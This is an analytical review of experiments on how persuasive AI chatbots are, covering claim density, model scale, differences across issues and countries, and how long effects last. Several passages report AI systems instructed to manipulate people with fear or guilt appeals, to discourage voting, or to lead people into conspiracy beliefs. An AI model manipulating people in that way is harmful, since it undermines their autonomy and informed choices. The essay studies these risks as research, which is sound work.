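Fast writing doesn't require a large model, since even one small enough to run on a laptop can produce 300 words far more quickly than a champion debater. If length and speed account for most of AI's lead over humans, AI can be well ahead of every human while a larger model is barely ahead of a smaller one. The two findings seem to conflict only if one assumes that large models have the same advantage over small ones that AI has over people.

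### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers. They automatically extracted the fact-checkable claims from each conversation and checked them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

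Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Under the constraint, their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by only 6.8. The restriction seems to have reduced the information the AI provided more than its rapport with participants.

The researchers also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans once they controlled for the number of claims, whether or not they included the constrained AI. They describe this pattern as "consistent with fact density accounting for much of AI's persuasive advantage".

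That wording rightly leaves open whether the claims caused the persuasion. As in the *Levers* study, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An AI that writes six times as much also has more room to explain, address objections and make its evidence relevant to the listener. Any of these could persuade the listener, and the number of claims would rise alongside them.

The 89% is also weaker evidence than it looks because it describes only a handful of group averages. Among humans, the fit rests on four classes of persuader that differ in talent, practice and preparation as well as in claims, so almost any skill that debaters have more of than ordinary workers would correlate with persuasion in the same way. Among the AI groups, much of the fit probably reflects the single difference between constrained and unconstrained conversations. The ratings could also be biased because people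 gave them after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may conclude that the arguments were strong.

The comparison with coached debaters is a better test. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

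| Second experiment | Turns | Words per reply | Words in total | Claims | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | about 61 | about 290 | about 4.6 | 9.7 pp |
| Constrained AI | 6.4 | 51 | about 330 | about 12 | 9.7 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 6.5 | 294 | about 1,900 | about 37 | 13.8 pp |

The totals are the number of turns multiplied by the words per reply, and they are approximate because the 294-word figure comes from the first experiment. The constrained AI made far more claims than the debaters but had an equal effect. Total words fit all three rows better than the number of claims does, because the debaters and the constrained AI wrote about the same amount.

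One possible reason is that a claim needs some explanation to persuade. The debaters used about 63 words per claim and the unconstrained AI about 52. The constrained AI used only 27, so it may have listed facts without showing why they mattered. The debaters may also have chosen better claims, or made up for their lack of facts with a human feel for the conversation. Three rows of data are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that persuasiveness doesn't depend only on the number of claims. In the *Levers* study, too, the reward model added far more persuasion than the extra claims could account for.

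Researchers could isolate the effect of claims by having the same AI write replies of equal length with different numbers of claims, then randomly assigning people to read them. If 300-word replies with two claims persuaded people as well as 300-word replies with six, something else about long replies would have to explain why they persuade.

### What another four points might take

Suppose that the number of claims causes the whole difference in persuasiveness between the constrained and unconstrained AI, and that each doubling of claims adds the same amount. The persuasive effect of each additional claim then shrinks quickly.

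Doublings from 12 to 37 claims = log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 1.62

Gain per doubling = 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 pp

Another 4.2 pp would require another 1.62 doublings of the number of claims, to about 114 per conversation (37 × 37 / 12). That is 77 more claims, compared with 25 for the first 4.2 pp. On this curve, the thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 pp and the thirty-eighth about 0.1 pp.

People would also have to read all this. Six replies of 294 words total 1,764 words, which take a little over seven minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute, or about half of a typical 14-minute conversation. If the AI kept the same number of words per claim, 114 claims would fill about 5,400 words and add about 15 minutes of reading (18 at 200 words a minute, 12 at 300). The whole conversation would then last about half an hour, even if people wrote no more themselves.

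The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Given the margin of error on the 4.2 pp gap alone, the gain per doubling of claims could be between about 1.7 and 3.4 pp. Another 4.2 pp would take about 200 claims at the lower rate and about 87 at the higher one. Compared with the coached debaters, the unconstrained AI made eight times as many claims and was 4.1 pp more persuasive, a gain of under 1.4 pp per doubling. At that rate, another 4.2 pp would take about 300 claims.

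The number of extra claims needed depends just as much on the shape of the curve. If every claim added the same amount, 25 more would be enough, for a total of 62. If the effect of claims approached a ceiling a little above 14 pp, no number would be enough. Two points aren't enough to tell these curves apart, for the same reason that a limited range of model sizes isn't enough to tell diminishing returns from a ceiling.

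Models may also run out of good facts. If they then use weaker material, as the UK AI Security Institute thinks possible, the hundredth claim would add less to persuasion than even this curve implies. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

A persuader that relies on volume could stall while its audience remained open to persuasion, either because readers have limited time or because the issue has a limited stock of good evidence. Attention is usually counted as part of an audience limit, but here it would limit only one method. An AI that found the three facts most relevant to a particular listener would need less of that listener's attention. A larger model might also be better at choosing those facts, though it has no such advantage in supplying a large number of facts.

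### Differences between the AI models

The AI persuaders were six commercial models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the most persuasive. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the researchers also describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the "consistently best-performing model", and they chose only that model for their experiment on charitable giving.

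Newer models did not always beat older ones. Claude Opus 4.1 ranks above GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which both came out later. Anthropic's newer model did better than its older one. OpenAI's two models are the pair furthest apart in age, but Clark names them together without ranking them. The ranking does not show how large the gaps are, and with six models a gap between neighbours could easily be noise.

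Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the AI's effect across the three experiments on attitudes, where it averaged about 12.9, 13.8 and 12.8 pp. The work began in October 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the later experiments probably included newer models. If those models had been much more persuasive, the average effect should have risen. The mix of models makes this weak evidence, but it is consistent with the small gains from scale in the *Levers* study.

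The limit on how far an audience can be persuaded may be the 13 or 14 pp that current AI achieves, rather than the 10 pp of the best humans. Models from four companies have similar average effects, which could be a sign of such a limit. But the debaters also had similar effects before anyone compared them with AI, and their plateau turned out to reflect how they worked. The models have a lot in common too. Hackenburg and colleagues gave all of them the same instruction to provide information, and all of them write long replies full of facts. If readers can take in only so many facts, models that share this method would level off together.

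These experiments can't show how much more persuasive a larger model is, because the researchers did not vary model size while holding training constant. A difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 could come from size, from training data or from how readily each model follows an instruction to argue one side. A test of scale would compare several sizes of one open model, with identical post-training, on this same audience, once with replies of unlimited length and once with 50-word replies. If larger models were more persuasive only when length was unlimited, their advantage would probably come from having more to say. If they were also more persuasive in 50-word replies, that would suggest they choose or phrase their arguments better.

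## How the room for persuasion differs by topic and by person

An average over many issues and thousands of people can hide a ceiling that exists on only some issues. In that case, larger models would be no more persuasive on those issues but a good deal more persuasive on others. The single-message experiment offers the most direct evidence on this, because Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much the benefit of model size varies between issues.

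### Returns to model size on ten issues

The slope for model size, which averaged 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm, had an estimated standard deviation of 0.87 pp across issues. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 95% of issues lie within two standard deviations of the average:

Range of slopes = 1.26 ± 2 × 0.87 ≈ −0.5 to 3.0 pp per log unit

For a tenfold increase in parameters, the gain in persuasion would range from about −1 to 7 percentage points across issues. A larger model would be far more persuasive on some issues and no more persuasive on others. The negative values probably reflect the assumption that gains follow a bell curve more than any issue on which larger models are less persuasive.

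This range is calculated as if the average and the standard deviation were exact, but ten issues are too few to estimate either precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 1.56. At the lower value, the slopes would range from about 0.2 to 2.3, and larger models would have at least a small advantage on nearly every issue. At the higher value, the slopes would range from about −1.9 to 4.4, and larger models would have no advantage on many issues. So the returns to scale seem to differ by issue, but it's unclear whether they ever fall to zero.

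Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two issues. Messages against affirmative action had a small average effect, and increasing model size soon added little. Messages for privatising more of veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, and the returns to size diminished less sharply. The researchers expect people to be more open to persuasion on issues that get less public attention, which may explain the contrast. But they picked these two issues out of ten, and the estimates for each come from only about 2,600 people spread over 24 models, a human writer and a control group.

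A better test uses the whole set of issues. If audiences cap the gains from better persuaders, the cap should matter most on issues with small average effects, and those issues should have flatter slopes. That would appear as a positive correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope. The estimated correlation is 0.35, but the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so the test can't distinguish a strong relationship in the predicted direction from no relationship or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

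Even a precise positive correlation would not establish a cap, because the same pattern can appear when nobody is near a limit. Suppose a small model writes a competent message half the time and a large one always does. If competent messages move people by 4 pp on one issue and 12 pp on another, the small model's average effects are 2 and 6 pp, and the large model's are 4 and 12 pp. The slope is flatter on the harder issue, with a gain of 2 pp instead of 6, but both gains come only from the large model's greater reliability.

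### Absolute and proportional gains

In that example, the large model's effect is double the small model's on both issues. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical case in which doubling a model's size adds 1 pp on an easy issue and 0.5 pp on a hard one. A campaign that needs votes cares about the absolute gain, which is smaller on the hard issue. The proportional gain is more useful for judging whether there is a ceiling. If resistance on an issue reduced every model's effect by the same factor, the proportional gain would be the same on easy and hard issues. A ceiling close to what persuaders already achieve would make it smaller on hard issues.

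The published estimates allow a rough comparison of issues with small and large average effects. The standard deviation of the average effect across issues is 2.32 pp, so the effect is about 3.5 pp on an issue one standard deviation below the mean and about 8.1 pp on an issue one standard deviation above it. The expected slope is 1.26 pp minus 0.87 times the correlation for the first issue, and 1.26 pp plus 0.87 times the correlation for the second. The table converts these slopes into the gain from doubling a model's parameters, using the best estimate of the correlation and both ends of its interval.

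| Average effect on the issue | Correlation −0.43 | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 pp | 1.1 pp (33%) | 0.7 pp (19%) | 0.4 pp (10%) |
| 5.8 pp | 0.9 pp (15%) | 0.9 pp (15%) | 0.9 pp (15%) |
| 8.1 pp | 0.6 pp (8%) | 1.1 pp (13%) | 1.4 pp (17%) |

At the best estimate, the hard issue gains less in percentage points but slightly more proportionally, which fits a multiplier better than a ceiling. At the top of the interval, it gains less on both measures, as expected under a ceiling, so the data can't rule out either explanation.

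The contest with human experts is a second comparison across issues, and here the persuaders clearly differ in effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten British policy stances. The true range is probably narrower, because random error spreads the estimates out. But the lead was statistically significant on every issue, so no issue had a ceiling low enough to hold the AI to the human level.

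### Headroom and resistance

A message about a policy may move people only slightly because they already agree and have little room to agree more, or because they disagree and resist changing their minds. A better persuader should gain least among supporters if lack of room matters most, and least among opponents if resistance matters most.

In the expert contest, the AI led human persuaders by 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and by 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. Differences in headroom would produce this pattern, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they may be part of the reason. As a hypothetical example, ratings of 30 and 70 at the two percentiles would leave 70 and 30 points of headroom. If persuaders moved people by a fixed share of that headroom, the AI's lead would be 2.3 times as large at the lower rating, close to the actual ratio of 2.4.

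This kind of headroom shrinks gradually. Someone at 70 could still rise by 30 points, about twice the AI's average effect, so the end of the scale doesn't stop them. They may already know the best arguments for their side, which leaves the AI with less to tell them.

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader. Some people near the midpoint would have crossed it anyway when asked a second time, so the 48% overstates the AI's effect. The gap of 16.5 pp (12.9 to 20.1) between AI and humans is more reliable, because such crossings should affect both groups about equally.

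Knowledge made a smaller difference. The AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Zaller argues that well-informed people are less likely to accept a message, but the AI's lead among them was still about three-quarters as large as among the less informed. Starting agreement and knowledge were the only two of 14 characteristics that significantly changed the AI's lead after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

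An experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating headroom from resistance. In the last week before the November 2024 election, 501 people talked with an AI about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The researchers divided participants by their starting support on a scale from 0 to 100 and randomly assigned them to different conversations.

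| Starting support | People | Comparison | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | AI arguing for "yes" against a control AI | 14.8 points towards "yes" (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | AI arguing for "yes" against AI arguing for "no" | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | 209 | AI arguing for "no" against a control AI | 5.6 points towards "no" (2.3 to 8.9) |

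The figure for the middle group combines movement in both directions, so each AI moved those people by about 11.4 points on average. Strong opponents moved at least that far, although their views were more extreme. This experiment therefore shows little sign that extreme views made opponents more resistant to contrary arguments.

Strong supporters moved much less than strong opponents. Both groups had at least 80 points of room to move towards the other side, so headroom can't explain the difference. Supporters may have known more about psychedelics, or the case for legalisation may have been stronger or less familiar than the case against. But the 9.3-point difference between the groups is no larger than its margin of error, so it could also be partly chance.

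In their US presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median answer was already 100. Among Trump supporters who started lower, those who talked to a pro-Trump AI ended 4.0 points above those who talked to a pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the gap was only 0.8 points, because they could not go any higher on the scale. For Harris supporters, the corresponding gaps were 5.2 and 0.5 points. The researchers also told the AI to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but this had no measurable effect.

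### Candidates and conspiracy theories

The same experiments show how much results can differ between electorates. Lin and colleagues asked people in the United States, Canada and Poland to rate their preference between two leading candidates from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for one of the two, chosen at random. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI instructed to be respectful and rely on facts.

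| Election | People with the standard instructions | Gap between opposing AIs (95% interval) | Average movement per AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 points |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 points |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 points |

Unlike the persuasive effects discussed so far, the gap in the third column is between two groups whose AIs argued for opposite sides, so it combines the effects of both AIs. Their average effect compared with no persuasion is half the gap, even if one AI was more persuasive than the other.

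*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary *Nature* published with the study, claims that "AI-driven persuasion operates on a different scale" from the modest effects of earlier campaigning. That seems right for Canada and Poland. In the US presidential race, however, a conversation had an average effect of 1.4 points, close to the 1.2 points by which the 2016 adverts studied by Coppock and colleagues moved candidate ratings. The two studies used different rating scales, but on this evidence talking to an AI about Harris and Trump had little more effect than watching an advert.

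One explanation is that Americans had little left to learn, as Kalla and Broockman argue about voters near an election. In the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand), the researchers suggest that people had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Similarly, the adverts that Hewitt and colleagues studied had their smallest effects in the presidential race.

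A second part of the Canadian and Polish experiments supports this account. Some participants talked to an AI instructed not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland, close to the American figure. An AI with no facts to offer might well persuade about as poorly as one with no *new* facts to offer. However, a reviewer pointed out that the instructions also barred rationality and critical thinking, so the loss of facts may not explain the whole drop.

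If a shortage of new information explains the American result, the limit is specific to the topic and the time. Americans whose views of Harris and Trump barely changed might change their views a lot about a candidate they had never heard of. In the presidential race, a larger model would be little more persuasive unless it found facts or arguments new to voters.

The comparison between countries can't prove this, because the experiments also differed in date, AI system and some of their questions. Within Canada, where Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the model, the gap between opposing AIs was 11.0 points with GPT, 10.6 with DeepSeek and 8.6 with Llama. These differences are small compared with the one between Canada and the United States, but each has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one model.

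Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they attribute the change to the facts and evidence the AI supplied. Such beliefs might seem even harder to change than views of presidential candidates, since believers often hold them against the word of every official source. Rand and his colleagues describe these effects as similar in size to those for the Canadian and Polish elections and the psychedelics measure. The election figures combine the effects of two opposing AIs, while a debunking conversation pushes in only one direction, so a similar figure implies that each debunking conversation changed people's views more than each election conversation did.

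How strongly people hold a belief is evidently a poor guide to how far they can be persuaded to change it. A conspiracy theory usually makes specific claims, and a believer may never have seen a detailed rebuttal of them, whereas a preference for a president rarely depends on one claim. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports that an AI can lead people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

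### Money, health and country

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results for politics carry over to other subjects. Google DeepMind ran nine studies of its own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then talked to the model for at least five turns while it argued for one option, and others read cards that favoured one option.

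The researchers counted how often people strengthened a view or crossed the midpoint of the scale in the intended direction, then compared the odds for the model with the odds for the cards. The model's advantage was largest in finance, smaller in public policy and smallest in health. In one health condition, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

The cards were unusually effective on health, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users, so the model had more to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The weak result on health may therefore reflect the model persuading less well, and it doesn't show that people resist persuasion on the topic.

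Changing the model's instructions had less effect than changing the topic. In half of the AI conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, these techniques appeared in 30.3% of its replies with the instructions and 8.8% without them, but people's opinions and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In finance and health, the instructions did change beliefs more often on some measures. The policy result is consistent with a limit on how far people can be persuaded, but also with manipulation being no more persuasive than ordinary argument.

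Results differed by country on every measure in all three domains. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US found no significant difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but were more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Apparently, people can be willing to act on a request even when their ratings have little room to change.

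These comparisons show how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much of that was due to the AI. The policies, funds and sums of money also varied by country. The study is good evidence that one country's results don't predict another's, but it can't be used to rank populations by how persuadable they are.

### How the choice of issues and people affects the estimates

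Researchers choose issues on which they can measure persuasion, and this choice affects any estimate of a general limit. For the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten stances from an earlier study by Tappin and colleagues. They chose only issues where short messages had measurably changed opinions and where the average views of Democrats and Republicans were both moderate.

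This choice removes the topics where a low ceiling is most likely, so the average effect of 5.77 pp is probably higher than it would be for ten issues drawn at random from political debate. The spread between issues is probably also narrower than in political debate as a whole, which makes it harder to detect any link between an issue's average effect and its slope. The range of −0.5 to 3.0 pp per log unit therefore describes issues on which people are fairly open to persuasion.

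A moderate average doesn't mean that individuals are moderate. On a scale from 0 to 100, a party whose members all answer 50 has the same average as one in which half answer 0 and half answer 100. In the second party, a message in favour can't raise the scores of the half already at 100, and the other half are as opposed as the scale allows.

Other experiments selected issues differently. In the expert contest, debaters chose the stances and probably favoured issues with plenty of good arguments. That should help human persuaders, but it may raise the AI's effect too. In the candidate experiments, most people discussed the policy that mattered most to them. A reviewer of the study noted that they may have held unusually firm opinions on it, in which case the effects would be larger on a policy they cared less about. The *Levers* study's 707 issues are a better basis for generalising, though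 the list still depends on what its compilers thought worth asking about.

The choice of participants probably raises the estimates. Everyone in these experiments agreed to take part, and Lin and colleagues told people beforehand that they would talk to an AI. Another reviewer wrote that people willing to do that may be more open to new arguments than people who would refuse. An exploratory analysis of the Canadian data found larger effects among people with more trust in AI. If trust also makes people more likely to volunteer, the experiments overestimate how far the public would move. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland also dropped out before the end.

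Selective recruitment can change both the average effect a study measures and the apparent gain from a stronger model. Suppose a weaker model moves volunteers by 8 percentage points and a stronger one moves them by 12, while everyone else moves a third as much in response to either model. If volunteers make up a third of the public, the average effects across the public are about 4.4 and 6.7 points. The stronger model's advantage shrinks from 4 points to 2.2, although its effect is still 50% larger.

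If the reluctant two-thirds instead have a true ceiling at 2 pp, the stronger model gains nothing among them, and no experiment on volunteers would reveal it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, but everyone in them had agreed to take part. To look for such a ceiling, researchers would need to draw both issues and people at random, and pay reluctant people enough to join.

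## Whether larger effects last and reach people outside experiments

Nearly all the AI effects described so far come from surveys taken minutes after a message or conversation. Someone whose view shifts 13 points in an afternoon may shift back within a month, and the chat has no effect on people who never open it. So even if nothing limits how far people shift during a conversation, human persuadability could still limit how much of that shift lasts.

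### What remains after months

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from their first experiment a month later. The immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations had been about 9 percentage points, and 36% to 42% of it remained, or roughly 3.3 to 3.8 points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the effects of persuasion by an AI and by a human lasted. The study randomly assigned Americans to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, to watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or to watch an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the chat and the teacher's video had both kept a little over half of their effect on a three-question index. The share that lasts evidently depends on how researchers ask, because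 on a yes-or-no version of the question about fees, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, less than 40% of its original size.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone the AI and the humans had tried to persuade. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated their issues again.

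| Persuader | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British issues | 1 month | about 9 pp | 3.3 to 3.8 pp | 36% to 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, college fees | 5 weeks | 9.1 pp | 5.2 pp | 57% |
| Teacher's video, college fees | 5 weeks | 8.7 pp | 4.9 pp | 56% |
| AI in the expert contest | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Humans in the expert contest | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

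The figures for college fees are conversions from a five-point answer scale.

The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' was not (−1.1 to 1.9). Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the four experiments but not this follow-up. However, they reused the registered statistical models and only replaced the immediate answers with the later ones, which left them little room to pick a flattering analysis. About a third of the original participants did not return, but return rates were similar whether people had talked to AI or to humans.

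AI's effect did not fade faster than the human effect, but the data don't show that AI persuasion lasts longer. If the humans had also kept 14% of their effect, about 1 pp would have remained, which is well within their margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long and rapid messages give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last.

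Some of the effect that faded may not have been persuasion. People who want to please the researchers may exaggerate their change of mind right after a chat and forget about it months later. If 3 of the 12.9 points came from such exaggeration, 19% of the AI's real effect lasted. By the same reasoning, the part that lasted for months is unlikely to be exaggeration.

The fading also seems to slow down. If the effect shrank by about 60% every month, as the *Levers* result might suggest, only about 0.1 pp of the original 12.9 pp would remain after five months. The measured effect was 1.9 pp. The two studies used different models and issues, but the gap is large enough to suggest that one part of the effect disappears within weeks and another part lasts much longer.

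### Whether fading evens out the persuaders

Months later, the AI was still 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) more persuasive than the humans, which is about 27% of its 5.6 pp lead among the same participants at the start. If people could permanently change their view on an issue by only a point or so, however good the persuader, the AI and the humans would have ended up with the same effect. The lead shrank by a smaller proportion than the AI's own effect did, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude much from this.

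This is modest evidence against a long-term ceiling that all persuaders share. It looks more like every effect shrinks by a similar proportion over time, so a better persuader keeps an advantage, but a much smaller one in percentage points.

For model scale, the consequence is easy to work out. A tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.59 pp straight after a conversation. If that gain fades in proportion to the rest of the effect:

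Gain left after 5 to 10 months = 1.59 × 0.14 ≈ 0.2 pp

Even a hundredfold increase would leave less than half a point. With a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the earlier examples, researchers would need about 125,000 people per model to measure a 0.2 pp difference with a margin of error of about 0.2 pp, so such an experiment is unlikely to be run.

The calculation assumes that all gains fade at the same rate, which nobody has tested for models of different sizes. If the gain from scale lasted as well as the AI's lead over humans did, about 0.4 pp would remain. If larger models mainly produce shallow agreement, the gain might disappear entirely. If persuasion fades by a fixed number of points regardless of who did the persuading, the whole 1.59 pp would remain. The expert contest counts against this last possibility, because the AI's effect fell by 11 points and the humans started with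 an effect smaller than 11 points.

### The arithmetic of repeated conversations

A campaign or a chatbot can talk to the same person more than once. Suppose each session adds g percentage points and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next session. The level just after a session is then:

New level = r × previous level + g

With g = 10 and r = 0.4, roughly the one-month figure, the level is 10 after the first session, 14 after the second, 15.6 after the third and 16.2 after the fourth. It stops rising when each session adds exactly what was lost since the last one:

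Long-run level = g / (1 − r) = 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7 pp

By the start of each session, the level has dropped back to 6.7 percentage points. This result is very sensitive to r, and therefore to how often sessions take place.

| Share kept until the next session | Level just after a session | Level just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 11.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 0.4 | 16.7 pp | 6.7 pp |
| 0.6 | 25 pp | 15 pp |
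| 0.8 | 50 pp | 40 pp |

The last row can't be right for an audience that starts at an average of 50, because everyone would have to reach the end of the scale. One correction is to assume that each session moves people a fixed share of their remaining distance to the end. If the first session moves them 10 of the 50 points, that share is 20%, and the long-run level with r = 0.4 falls from 16.7 to 14.7 pp.

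Slower fading, by contrast, would make the combined effect larger than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that people lose the same share of the effect in every interval, but the follow-ups suggest that some of each conversation's effect lasts for many months. If eleven monthly conversations each had an effect of 10 pp, and each effect faded separately to 40% after one month and to no less than 14% by the tenth, their combined effect just after the last conversation would be at least 10 × (1 + 0.4 + 9 × 0.14), or about 27 pp.

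Repetition would also enlarge the gain from model scale. With monthly sessions, an extra 1.59 pp per session would become 1.59 / 0.6, or about 2.7 pp, in the long run. The larger model's proportional advantage would stay the same.

All of this assumes that g stays at 10, which there is good reason to doubt. If conversations persuade mainly by telling people things they didn't know, a second conversation on the same issue has less to offer. If g halves each time, the level after successive sessions is 10, 9, 6.1 and 3.7 pp, so it falls even though the conversations continue. A larger model might still supply new information in the tenth session because it contains more. No experiment with a single conversation could detect this return to scale, and nobody has shown that it exists.

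Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade quickly and add up over several exposures. The formula for repeated conversations depends on the same two assumptions, and the assumption that effects add up needs separate evidence.

### Habituation and lost trust

People may also tire of a persuader. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, draw on two explanations for why repetition can backfire: fatigue with hearing the same message, and reactance, the resentment people feel when someone pushes them. Responses can differ between groups. In research summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people were repeatedly shown climate messages. Those who distrusted scientific authority found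 the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support climate policies, while those who trusted it became more likely to support them.

The clearest sign that people habituate to an AI persuader comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants were paid to answer ten questions correctly while a partner argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid a bonus for success, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. On the first question, people chose Claude's answer about 13 percentage points more often than the human's. That lead shrank by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 found a decline of 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders'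 influence did not decline over the quiz.

Boredom doesn't explain this well, because Claude's success fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one were also less willing to follow Claude afterwards. They chose its answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. People who resisted a human persuader in the same way did not become less willing to follow that persuader. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI once it had proved unreliable, although this part of their analysis was exploratory.

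This is much like the vigilance Mercier describes, and it could restrain a persuader more over many sessions than in one. But the AI's unreliability was easy to notice in the quiz, because about half of its arguments were for wrong answers and people could sometimes answer the questions themselves. In the expert contest, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Someone who can't tell that a claim about pensions is false has no reason to trust the AI less next time.

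Trust in an AI may even grow when it is helpful. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, a month-long study from 2025, people discussed possible misinformation with an AI in several sessions. The rate at which they agreed with the AI during the conversations rose from 20.9% in the first week to 28.5% in the fourth, with most of the rise by the second week. Agreement in a chat isn't the same as a change of opinion compared with a control group, but simple habituation would have made agreement fall.

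Other studies cover several sessions without measuring what each one adds. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italians discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how much it had changed their opinion. The study had no control group, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything, so those who disliked the experience had probably left. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment with environmental chatbots and animated characters, has a group that received no intervention. But everyone assigned to a chatbot or character was due to meet it repeatedly, so the design can't separate the effect of the second meeting from that of the first.

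To estimate g and r, researchers would need to randomly assign the number of conversations and the time between them, and survey people before and after each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also say future work should test repeated conversations. Until then, the 16.7 pp figure only illustrates how effects could add up and shouldn't be used as an estimate.

A small study suggests that some changes hardly fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot urged 47 people who had rated certain behaviour as fairly immoral to judge it more leniently. Their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after the chat and was 7.0 at a later follow-up. With so few people, the study could easily have missed partial fading. Still, if r is close to 1 for some beliefs, repetition would matter far more for them than for opinions about taxes or pensions.

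### Signing and giving

The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when the aim is a single act, such as signing a petition or donating money, because the act still counts if the person later loses enthusiasm.

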